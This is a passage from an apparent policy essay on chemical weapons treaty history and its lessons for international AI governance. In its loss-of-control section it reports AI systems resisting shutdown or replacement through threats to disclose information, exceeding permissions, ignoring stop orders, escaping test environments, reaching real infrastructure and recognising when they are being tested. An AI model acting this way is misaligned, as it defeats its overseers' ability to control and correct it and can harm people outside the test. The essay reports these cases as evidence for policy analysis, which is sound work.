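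The Soviet position then changed in stages. In 1982 the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors at the sites where it would destroy its weapons. In March 1987 it admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons, and in April it announced that it had stopped making them. Britain had made mandatory inspections easier to accept in 1986 by proposing that a host could offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors take samples around a building. On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went further than the British proposal and accepted the American version, which made inspections mandatory with no right of refusal.

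Soviet secrecy had also misled Western governments. In December 1987 Moscow declared that it held no more than 50,000 tons of chemical agents. NATO estimates had reached 300,000 tons, and in some cases 700,000, but by the end of 1989 the United States had reportedly lowered its estimate to around 50,000. Secret estimates had made the problem look larger than it probably was, as they had with small Soviet earthquakes during the test ban talks.

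Bernauer attributes the change mainly to developments inside the Soviet Union and its allies. The change came four months before the INF Treaty, in which the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection of its missile bases. Shevardnadze offered no new finding about gas. In January 1989 he said of his government's delay, "yes, we did wait too long".

### Iraq and the UN investigators

Meanwhile Iraq was using gas against Iran. Iran reported the first attacks in 1981, and Iraq began using gas on a large scale in about 1984, as it tried to stop big Iranian offensives. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, but Iraq had reserved the right to retaliate in kind and sometimes claimed that Iran had used gas first.

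The UN secretary-general sent experts to the region in 1984. They found that mustard gas and a nerve agent, probably tabun, had been used, but did not say by whom. In 1985 a Spanish doctor from that team examined Iranian soldiers in British, Belgian and West German hospitals and confirmed new attacks. Another team reported in 1986. In 1987 investigators visited both sides of the front, and their evidence clearly pointed to Iraq.

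The attacks continued, and in March 1988 gas killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the Iraqi town of Halabja. Iraq refused to admit a UN team, so the evidence came from private organisations. The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in a resolution that May. In August it decided to consider measures against any future user, but by then Iran and Iraq had stopped fighting.

The UN experts did international scientific work on chemical weapons at the request of governments, and produced eight conclusive reports. They established what had happened on particular battlefields, in effect checking compliance with the Geneva Protocol, which had no inspectors of its own. They did not estimate how likely or how severe a future gas war would be.

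The Iran–Iraq War suggested that gas could help a country whose enemy could not reply in kind, which might tempt other governments to acquire it. By the late 1980s, between 10 and 20 countries besides the superpowers allegedly had chemical weapons, and Iranian officials hinted in 1987 that their country might produce some. This spread made a worldwide ban more attractive to the United States and the Soviet Union, since larger stocks of their own would not stop poorer countries from making gas.

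Industrial countries first tried to slow the spread of chemical weapons with export controls. From 1985 the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 20 countries and the European Commission, coordinated national controls on the ingredients. By 1989 it had nine chemicals on its core list and more than 40 on a warning list. Many developing countries objected that the controls kept technology from them while other countries kept their chemical weapons. Delegates from countries without a chemical industry had made much the same complaint in Geneva in 1925. A treaty that bound every country would remove at least the objection that others kept their weapons.

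### Paris and Canberra

Halabja and the earlier attacks led President Reagan to propose a conference on the Geneva Protocol, which France hosted in January 1989. Delegates from 149 countries condemned the use of chemical weapons and called for an early ban. To get everyone to attend, the organisers had agreed beforehand that the conference would not accuse Iraq. Some Arab governments said they could not renounce chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones, but the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France kept that link out of the final document. Egypt has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

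The Paris conference seems to have raised expectations more than it changed positions. Eleven countries joined the Protocol around that time, and others declared they had no chemical weapons. But the Geneva negotiators made no significant progress that year on the main political disputes, including how fast to destroy stocks and how to run inspections on demand.

Chemical companies had a more practical influence. In October 1987 the American manufacturers' association, whose members made about 90% of the country's chemicals, announced its support for the treaty. It wanted protection for trade secrets, because an inspector reading a plant's production records could learn information that a competitor would pay for. In September 1989 Australia hosted a meeting of companies and 66 governments in Canberra. The original subject was controlling trade in dangerous ingredients, but developing countries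 objected and the organisers changed it to support for the treaty. At the meeting, the world's chemical industry collectively endorsed a ban for the first time.

Companies mostly took an interest after negotiations had sped up in 1986 and 1987, so they can't have caused the change. They did matter for ratification and for whether inspectors could work inside factories without constant resistance. By comparison, the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, partly because it might expose companies' secrets.

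### The American decision to give up retaliation

By 1989 the United States was the main country trying to keep some chemical weapons during a ban. Bush, now president, told the UN General Assembly that September that the United States would destroy 98% of its stock within eight years of a treaty taking effect, if the Soviet Union joined. It would keep the last 2% until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. His administration also considered asking for the right to keep producing binary weapons after the treaty took effect. Other delegations feared this would give governments a reason to stay armed.

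Bush and Gorbachev signed a separate agreement on 1 June 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against the treaty, the two sides missed an end-of-year deadline for settling inspection procedures, and the agreement never took effect. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments expected the worldwide treaty to replace the agreement. Signing it still showed other countries that the two countries with the most chemical weapons were prepared to give up most of them.

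In early 1991 American and allied forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait. They had prepared for gas attacks, but Iraq did not use gas against them. The United States had threatened unspecified severe consequences, and its army won quickly with conventional weapons. This was weak evidence about what had deterred Saddam Hussein, but it weakened the argument that the United States needed its own chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks.

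On 13 May 1991 Bush announced that the United States would give up chemical weapons for any purpose, including retaliation, once the treaty was in force. He also dropped the plan to keep 2% of the stockpile. The decision removed an obstacle that his own government had created, and the Gulf War probably influenced its timing. Chemical weapons had become less valuable to the United States because it no longer faced the Soviet army in Central Europe, where American planners had most wanted a chemical deterrent, and because binary weapons had been troublesome to produce. Iraq had also shown the harm that other countries with chemical weapons could do.

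Inspection on demand remained difficult to negotiate until the end. Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, explained in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that negotiators had first imagined dramatic visits as a last resort, and that settling their scope was particularly difficult. In 1991 the United States retreated from its own original demand, much as it had over missile factories in 1987. Under the final text, a host cannot refuse an inspection, but it can shield secrets unrelated to the suspected breach and may take up to 108 hours to let inspectors inside the site's perimeter. No party requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

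Negotiators agreed on the final draft in August 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty* (1992) reported that the nearly 200-page text required countries to destroy all their stocks and production plants within ten years of the treaty taking effect. The United States took much longer and destroyed its last declared weapons in 2023.

### Lists, thresholds and trial inspections

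Most of those pages specify which chemicals inspectors should look for and where, a question scientists could help answer. The convention applies the General Purpose Criterion, as the Biological Weapons Convention had done in 1972, so it bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or holds for use as a weapon. But inspectors cannot watch every chemical, so the negotiators drew up three lists, called schedules. They built on a 1985 Swedish proposal to sort chemicals by the risk they posed to the treaty, which, as Bernauer explains, combined how toxic a chemical was with what people could use it for. The negotiators also considered how much controls would disrupt peaceful industry.

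| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin, a nerve agent | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Phosgene, a choking gas |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Inks and dyes | Plastics, in very large amounts |
| Limit on amount | 1 tonne for a whole country | None | None |
| Site must declare it above | Special rules | 1 tonne a year | 30 tonnes a year |
| Routine inspection possible above | Special rules | 10 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

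Phosgene shows how the convention assigns chemicals to its schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the convention, and the first test for Schedule 1 in its *Annex on Chemicals* is whether a chemical has been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon. Phosgene meets that test, since it probably caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War. But Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and factories use phosgene to make plastics. It is lethal enough for Schedule 2, though the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) says that chemicals on that list should be "not produced in large commercial quantities". Phosgene is produced in such quantities, so it is on Schedule 3, while chemicals that have killed far fewer people are on the stricter schedules.

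A list that ranked chemicals only by harm would therefore have put strict limits on phosgene. Those limits would have disrupted a large industry, and inspectors would have spent much of their time in ordinary plastics factories.

Negotiators set the thresholds through a mixture of technical advice and bargaining. Some delegations, mostly Western, wanted thresholds to match the amount of gas that would matter in a war. Nobody could agree on that amount, because it depends on a country's location, its enemies and how useful it thinks gas is. Scientists could work out how much of an ingredient a shell needs, but governments had to decide how many shells they could tolerate a rival hiding. The 30-tonne threshold still determines which British sites must file a forecast each year, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies.

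Negotiators also tested inspections in real factories before they agreed on the rules. At least 18 countries, including Brazil, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union, reported on trials in 1988 and 1989. Inspectors found it hard to decide which part of a plant to inspect when the same equipment made several products. Careful checks of a plant's records might reduce the need for sampling, which companies disliked. West Germany tried short, unannounced checks for undeclared chemicals and concluded that inspectors could finish one within a few hours.

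Britain tested inspections on demand at military sites, including stores of conventional ammunition. Canada and the Netherlands ran a joint trial and reported on it in January 1991 to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. Like the seismologists' work on detecting nuclear tests, these trials came before a treaty and did not study the harm the weapons cause. They also let governments and companies find out what inspection would cost them before the treaty text was final.

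### A scientific board after the treaty

The convention set up a permanent source of scientific advice, but only after governments had agreed on the ban. France had proposed a scientific council in 1989, and the final text directed the OPCW's director-general to establish a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. The commission that prepared for the new organisation left the board's terms of reference unresolved, as the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004) records, and member states adopted them on 5 December 1997, after the convention had entered into force on 29 April. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, the board's tasks include contributing to the conferences at which members review the treaty.

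Governments banned chemical weapons first and sought scientific advice afterward, to learn whether new chemistry was making the ban out of date. In 2013, for example, the director-general asked the board which riot control agents countries should declare.

The board has had trouble assessing weapons that governments keep secret. In 2013 it reported that it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks, a family of nerve agents described by a former Soviet scientist, existed. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer. Member states added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first change they had ever made to the lists. So even after the convention had its own scientific advisers, an attack did more to change the lists than an assessment had. Novichok weapons were already illegal because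 the convention's ban does not depend on the lists.

### The four questions

The UN's 1969 study and the WHO's 1970 study were international expert reports on the harm from chemical and biological weapons, and both appeared long before most governments settled their final positions. But if these reports had driven the negotiations, governments would probably have acted on them in the 1970s. The positions that changed in 1987 and 1991 concerned inspectors and retaliation, which neither report discussed much.

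Negotiators constantly used expert knowledge, but it concerned toxicity, factory processes and detection. The convention's lists of chemicals do contain a kind of risk assessment, but it measures the risk that a particular chemical poses to a ban governments already wanted, so it could not have been their reason to negotiate.

Governments had agreed since at least 1925 that gas was abhorrent, but for most of the next 65 years they disagreed about whether they needed it. The fourth question therefore has to distinguish here between agreeing that a weapon is terrible and agreeing that everyone would be safer without it. Science contributed to the first kind of agreement only after soldiers and their families had learned the main facts, and strategic calculation determined the second.

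### The rival explanations

The end of the Cold War best explains the timing, since the two governments with the largest declared stocks agreed to give them up as their rivalry faded. It explains the details less well. The structure of the treaty dates from 1984, when relations were poor, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle of inspections without a right of refusal in 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell. Bush also dropped his insistence on keeping the last 2% of US stocks after Iraq had replaced Moscow as the more pressing chemical threat.

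Iraq's gas attacks probably contributed to the treaty slowly, by persuading the superpowers that the spread of gas was a bigger problem than each other's stocks. The Paris conference and Bush's decision ten weeks after the Gulf War ended are evidence for a faster effect, but Iraq used gas for years while the Security Council did very little, and the Paris delegates would not name Iraq. It is hard to see how similar attacks in 1975 could have led to a treaty, because the Soviet government refused inspectors at the time.

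The moral taboo is harder to weigh because it existed throughout. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that neither the cruelty of gas nor its uselessness explains why people single it out. Only about one in 13 gas casualties in the First World War died, and officers who wanted to keep gas argued in the 1920s that it was more humane than high explosive. Price traces the taboo partly to accidents of history. Governments at the Hague conference of 1899 banned shells designed to spread gas before armies had seriously tried them, and later diplomats inherited a rule they might not have written themselves.

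The taboo did not stop Italy from gassing Ethiopians in the 1930s, or Iraq from gassing Iranians and Kurds. Price thinks Italy did so partly because Europeans saw the ban as a rule between "civilised" nations. The taboo already existed in 1925, so it cannot by itself explain why a treaty came in 1993, but it does help explain what kind of treaty governments wrote. They had spent two decades capping nuclear missiles, which can kill far more people, but nobody in Geneva seriously proposed a permanent agreement letting each superpower keep an equal stock of nerve gas.

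## Whether AI's dangers are like those of a weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention could ban nerve gas without closing the pesticide industry, because the ban depends on a chemical's intended use. AI is harder to divide by use, because one system can write ordinary software, find weaknesses in a rival's computer network and explain laboratory procedures to someone who wants to make a pathogen. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, therefore treats autonomous weapons, AI that pursues the wrong goals and biological engineering as separate problems that need separate solutions.

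Four dangers come up most often in discussions of an AI treaty.

| Danger | Who causes the harm | Who suffers it | Can rival states see it for themselves? | Do they need shared evidence first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | A government, on purpose | Enemy soldiers and civilians | Partly, since they see weapons in use but not software | Probably not |
| Cyberattack | Governments and criminals | Companies and public services | They see the damage, but often not who did it or whether AI helped | Mainly about who did it |
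| Biological or chemical weapons | Individuals and small groups, possibly states | Potentially people in every country | Not before an attack, though they can test AI systems | Some, on how much AI adds |
| Loss of control | A developer, by accident | Potentially everyone, including the developer's own country | Mostly not, because the developer sees the signs first | Yes |

### Military use

An army that uses AI to choose targets means to harm its enemy, so of AI's dangers, this one is most like those that earlier arms treaties dealt with. Governments can see the results of a strike without a scientific panel, although they may not know whether AI played a part. Wan and colleagues linked the strike on the school in Minab to an AI targeting system, but press reports gave outdated target data and human error as the likely cause.

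Trager expects worse from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. An attacker could build them in very large numbers, and a victim might not be able to tell who had sent them. In December 2021, after eight years of discussing these weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons, governments could agree only on ten more days of talks. Wan and colleagues found that the major powers were still resisting binding rules in 2026.

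Trager's explanation is that some powerful countries gave up chemical and biological weapons because they had others they thought worked better, but they expect autonomous weapons to become more useful, since these may strike precisely and keep their operators out of danger. A scientific report on the harm from autonomous weapons would probably not change that judgment, just as the UN's 1969 report did not persuade governments to give up gas.

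The main international assessments would help little here anyway. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, acknowledges that military AI matters but does not examine it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, and has no section on armed forces. The public evidence on military AI is therefore thinner than on the other three dangers and comes largely from journalists.

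Rivals may still misjudge each other's strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could go to war with each expecting to win. This differs from the missile talks, where each side could rely on its own satellites, but the uncertainty is about how strong the rival is, not how much harm the weapons would do.

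Military AI could also cause accidents. Trager notes that autonomous systems built to outwit each other have to be unpredictable, even to the people who designed them. Rival armies have a common interest in avoiding a battle that neither commander ordered, and in this case exchanging test results might help them recognize that interest.

### Cyberattack

Bengio and colleagues compared trends in cybercrime between 2024 and 2025 with reports on how criminals use AI. Much of the increase in cybercrime involved ransomware, software that locks or steals data for ransom. The volume of data stolen with ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%, and ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87%. But Bengio and colleagues judged that AI probably contributed less than other factors, and warned that attacks may seem more frequent partly because defenders have become better at detecting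 them.

Tests of the AI systems themselves are more informative. According to the World Internet Conference, advanced models have carried out multi-step attacks on their own in practice networks that nobody was defending, after testers gave them explicit instructions and network access. The models could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target. This last judgement may already be out of date, because it relies on a document about GPT-5.6 that OpenAI published in July 2026, and OpenAI has since released a newer model.

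Governments can test for this danger without a rival's help, and institutes in Britain and China already test advanced models. It is harder to establish who carried out a particular attack and whether an AI system helped. Shared evidence would be useful for this, and the nearest precedent is the UN teams that investigated gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq War, not a panel that estimates future harm.

Few countries are ready to share such evidence. The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries had prepared to govern AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Public counts are a poor substitute. The OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards of all kinds in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It collects them from the media, so the rise partly reflects what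 journalists choose to cover.

The bigger obstacle to a treaty is that the same ability serves attackers and defenders. A system that finds a weakness for a thief can also find it for the owner, who can then repair it. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad restrictions could hold back defenders, while attackers could keep using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. Intelligence agencies also want to break into foreign networks, and a scientific assessment would not change that.

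### Biological and chemical weapons

People who worry about AI and germ weapons mostly worry about individuals and small groups, since the major governments already have scientists who know how to make such weapons. Trager observed in 2022 that the tools for modifying genes were spreading to more biologists and students. AI could spread the expertise as well.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Researchers have also used an AI model to design a heavily modified virus, though it infects only bacteria. In an early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a program meant to make molecules less toxic, so that it made them more toxic instead.

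These results do not show that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon. Researchers test this with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. The early studies found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may not have been representative, and the models they used soon became outdated. A later study by Anthropic, an American AI company, found that systems without safeguards substantially helped participants with tasks that stood in for steps towards acquiring a biological weapon.

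Researchers use stand-in tasks partly because a realistic test might break national security laws or even the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaties that ban these weapons therefore make it harder to measure how much AI adds to the danger. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a weapon.

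James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because an attack is unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. American officials reached a similar conclusion in 1969, although their own trials in the Pacific had suggested that the weapons worked. Lewis's argument is also stronger for armies than for an individual who doesn't care where the disease spreads.

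Rival governments have less reason to disagree here than on military AI, because none of them gains if a terrorist releases a pathogen. They could agree on measures with few drawbacks without knowing exactly how much AI adds to the danger. Trager proposes a mandatory international system for screening orders for custom DNA, since most suppliers already screen their customers voluntarily and a criminal can go to one that does not. Limits on the AI tools themselves would also hinder medical researchers, so a government would want better evidence before agreeing to them.

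### Loss of control

A developer loses control of an AI system if the system acts against the developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. Nobody intends the resulting harm, and the people nearest to the system might suffer it first.

The World Internet Conference cites incidents from 2026 in which AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments. An OpenAI model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In three incidents at Anthropic, models reached outside systems from test environments that had been set up incorrectly. The OpenAI case is better evidence of a control problem, since the Anthropic cases began with human error.

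In 2025 Anthropic ran laboratory tests that placed models from several companies in a fictional business, and some threatened to disclose sensitive information to prevent the business from replacing them or shutting them down. In laboratory tests at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, some models exceeded their permissions or did not stop when a person told them to.

These results fall far short of a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance of one. The World Internet Conference describes the evidence on catastrophic risk as mainly capability tests and expert judgement, and says the likelihood and triggering conditions remain uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a research topic. Tests have also become less reliable,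 because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested.

The numbers from surveys measure opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey predates all the incidents described here.

Loss of control is therefore most like the invisible pollutant. A rival government usually learns of a warning sign only if the developer publishes it. OpenAI and Anthropic did so, but no government could count on a rival's secret programme to do the same. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. The closest thing to shared evidence is the report by Bengio and colleagues. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated its advisers.

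### The two examples combined

In the weapons example, a weapon gave its holder a gain of 3 and its rival a loss of 5. In the pollutant example, each country lost 10 in an accident. AI could cause both kinds of loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI's civilian value raises the holder's gain from 3 to 8, that the rival's loss stays at 5, and that if both countries build AI, there is a probability *p* of an accident in which each loses 10.

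If both build, each gets 8 − 5 − 10*p*, or 3 − 10*p*. Under a ban each gets 0, so both are better off with a ban only if *p* is above 0.3. If the gain were still 3, each would get −2 − 10*p* when both build, and both would be better off with a ban at any *p*.

| Gain to the holder | Result for each country if both build | A ban pays if *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 − 10*p* | Any value |
| 6 | 1 − 10*p* | Above 0.1 |
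| 8 | 3 − 10*p* | Above 0.3 |
| 12 | 7 − 10*p* | Above 0.7 |
| 16 | 11 − 10*p* | No value is high enough |

So whether governments need a risk assessment first depends on how large they think AI's benefits are. A government that sees AI mainly as a weapon can want a ban without any estimate of accident risk, while one that expects AI to transform its economy would need very strong evidence of danger. Two governments could accept the same estimate of 0.4 for *p* and still disagree about a ban because one puts the gain at 6 and the other at 12. Agreeing on the size of the benefits might help a treaty as much as agreeing on the size of the risks.

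Both countries may want a ban and still race. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and each country's programme contributes half of the risk. If both build, each gets −1. If A stops and B continues, A loses 5 to B's advantage and expects to lose another 2 from an accident, for a total of −7, so A keeps building. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict this reasoning in a 2025 paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues. They compare the choice to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

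Evidence of danger would also make a ban easier to enforce. With *p* at 0.4, a country that cheats gets 6 if nobody notices and −1 if the rival notices and builds too. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 6/7, or about 86%, compared with 60% in the original weapons example. If both governments came to believe that *p* was 0.6, those values would fall to 5 and −3, and a detection chance of 63% would be enough to deter cheating. A shared assessment could therefore partly make up for weak inspection, as long as a country considering cheating believed it too.

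The example assumes that governments must give up the whole technology or none of it. If they could instead remove the weapon, worth 3, and the risk of accidents while keeping civilian uses worth 5, each would get 5 under the limits. That is better than 3 − 10*p* for any *p*, so they would not need to agree on the risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly like this when it lets factories keep using phosgene to make plastics. A treaty might similarly separate some military uses of AI from civilian ones. Doing this for loss of control would be much harder, because the general ability that makes a system valuable to a business may also make it hard to control.

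### The view that AI fits neither pattern

Lewis argues that AI is not a weapon, although it can improve existing weapons and perhaps create new ones. Governments can limit missiles by range and payload, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to write a limit that would last. Governments have already banned some of the uses they fear, so Lewis would amend the existing agreements and thinks the world may never need one specifically for AI. He also believes that governments must agree on what the threat is before they can negotiate. He therefore calls demands for an international agreement premature.

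Chatham House gave two further reasons in June 2023. AI had produced "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk, unlike the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Nuclear bombs also require special materials such as plutonium, which leave traces that inspectors can detect, while AI is mostly software.

AI does not fit the environmental pattern well either. Climate scientists can measure emissions and relate them to warming, but AI has no comparable unit, and the harm it does depends on who uses it and for what. Together, these arguments suggest that governments have neither a distinct weapon to bargain over nor a single harm for a panel to measure. If so, the histories of arms control and environmental treaties are both poor guides for AI.

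The two authorities disagree about what to do next. Chatham House recommends an international body modelled on the IPCC and an approval process for AI products similar to the one for drugs. It rejects the comparison with weapons but accepts something close to doing a scientific risk assessment first. Lewis wants governments to share a perception of the threat but does not ask for a scientific assessment to produce it. His example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he says inspired a generation of agreements, though documents on the 1963 test ban suggest it played a smaller role.

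Later evidence has weakened Chatham House's argument but not refuted it. In 2023 the institute described many of the concerns as hypothetical. By the end of 2026 AI systems had broken out of test environments and affected real computers, and leading developers had added safeguards they had not previously thought necessary. There is now hard evidence of warning signs, but nothing comparable to Hiroshima has happened, and the World Internet Conference still found little real-world exposure to catastrophic risk in November 2026.

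Lewis's proposal to amend existing treaties works best for biological weapons, because a treaty against them already exists. It does little about loss of control, because the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing weapons, and a company that loses control of its AI system has not tried to make one. His demand for lasting thresholds also goes beyond what past treaties needed. The Biological Weapons Convention contains no thresholds, and negotiators settled those in the Chemical Weapons Convention through years of bargaining that began before anyone knew what the thresholds would be.

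In the RAND Corporation report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) offers a less pessimistic version of the "neither" view. He compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right model depends on how AI develops. An AI system that could do great harm, takes vast resources to build and depends on physical equipment might suit international control like that for nuclear technology. A dangerous system that many people can obtain would be closer to genetic engineering, and one with minimal risks closer to the internet. A system could move between these groups as it becomes cheaper to copy, so a treaty designed for one stage might not suit the next.

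### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz found that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Her review covers 43 works on the early years of atomic energy, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. These works tend to list the same differences between AI and nuclear technology, including AI's rapid progress, the difficulty of monitoring software and the leading role of private companies. But she found that scholars often use nuclear history to describe strategic problems precisely, to learn from failures and to show that ambitious proposals have been taken seriously before.

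One of those failures is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI rivalry stable. A panel of scientists could not create that understanding alone, because it also depends on the powers' strategic calculations.

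Hatz's selection probably favours the nuclear comparison, because she included only works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. An author who thought the comparison useless would have had little reason to write such a work. She mentions newspaper and magazine articles that strongly criticise the idea of a nuclear-style agency for AI, but did not include them in the 43 works.

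### Private companies and the problem of definition

Governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated over, whereas private companies develop the most advanced AI. FIIA notes that the American military now depends heavily on civilian innovation, and that the US government has to weigh safety rules against its wish to lead. AI experts also have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes did, which might make them less credible as an epistemic community.

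Private ownership sets AI apart from missiles, but not from poison gas or pollution. Private firms owned most of the Western chemical plants that the Chemical Weapons Convention opened to inspectors, and an industrial company discharged the mercury at Minamata. Governments wrote treaties that bound such companies through national law. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, though they gave up very little business. An AI company that had to stop developing its main product would lose far more.

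A more important difference is that AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own products. Anthropic ran the uplift study that found substantial help, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the accounts of their own incidents. Other governments may distrust such evidence, just as they distrust a country's study of a pollutant it profits from. The companies' incentives could lead them to either overstate or understate the dangers. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying that portrays the United States as racing China comes from the technology industry, which benefits from loose regulation. Independent testing partly addresses this problem, and Britain's AI Security Institute has already published an evaluation of one of Anthropic's models.

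Deciding what a treaty should limit is also hard. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by what it can do, without a fixed threshold for computing power, because the frontier keeps moving. This definition makes sense for a study but would be difficult to enforce as a rule. FIIA thinks it would be very hard to agree on which of AI's many dangers to put first, and suggests starting with narrow military subjects such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing. It judged in early 2024 that even these seemed unlikely to produce an agreement soon.

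The usual reply is to limit advanced chips, as Scher and colleagues and several of the works Hatz reviews propose. One of those works, by Mauricio Baker, argues that inspectors could make AI no harder to check than what nuclear inspectors have already handled. Girish Sastry and colleagues accept that the comparison with uranium has limits, since chips are not radioactive and a trained model can spread as a computer file. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Chip controls might therefore gain time without settling what a permanent treaty should ban.

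The General Purpose Criterion, the other obvious reply, could cover an AI system built to make a pathogen. It cannot easily cover loss of control, because it depends on the developer's purpose, and a company whose system escapes may have wanted only to sell software. To address that danger, negotiators would have to ban or license something that people build for legitimate reasons, as environmental treaties do, and convince governments that the risk justified the restrictions. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

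## What governments have agreed on AI since 2023, and why

Since 2023 some governments have commissioned international scientific reports on AI in the hope that a shared understanding would lead to cooperation, while the United States and China have bargained with each other directly. By early December 2026 neither effort had produced a binding international limit on AI weapons or on the most capable AI systems.

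### The report commissioned at Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. Britain also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report on those dangers. An interim version came out in May 2024, and DSIT, the British technology ministry, published the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris. Nearly 100 experts contributed, and 30 governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated advisers.

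The 2025 edition gives no single estimate of the chance that people will lose control of AI. A Guardian article, reposted on e-mc2.gr as *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, quotes the report's finding that expert opinion varies "greatly". Some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and others think the chance is modest but the harm so severe that it deserves attention. A report that records such different views as reasonable would not bring together the two countries in the pollutant example.

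In Paris that February, about 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security, so it was not rejecting the science it had funded. Still, the first summit after the full report was published ended with less agreement than the summit that had commissioned it.

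The 2026 edition came out in February, this time without an American nominee among its advisers. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a session on the report held on 20 February with Singapore's digital minister and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio said there that the main new risk was the rapid rise of AI agents, systems that can work alone for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another. Although the report had identified this danger in advance, within five months agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's computers.

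Neither edition has been the starting point for negotiations on binding limits the way the IPCC's first report was for climate negotiators. So far, the 2026 edition has most clearly influenced a second scientific assessment.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Two members are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia, and all serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, co-chair the panel.

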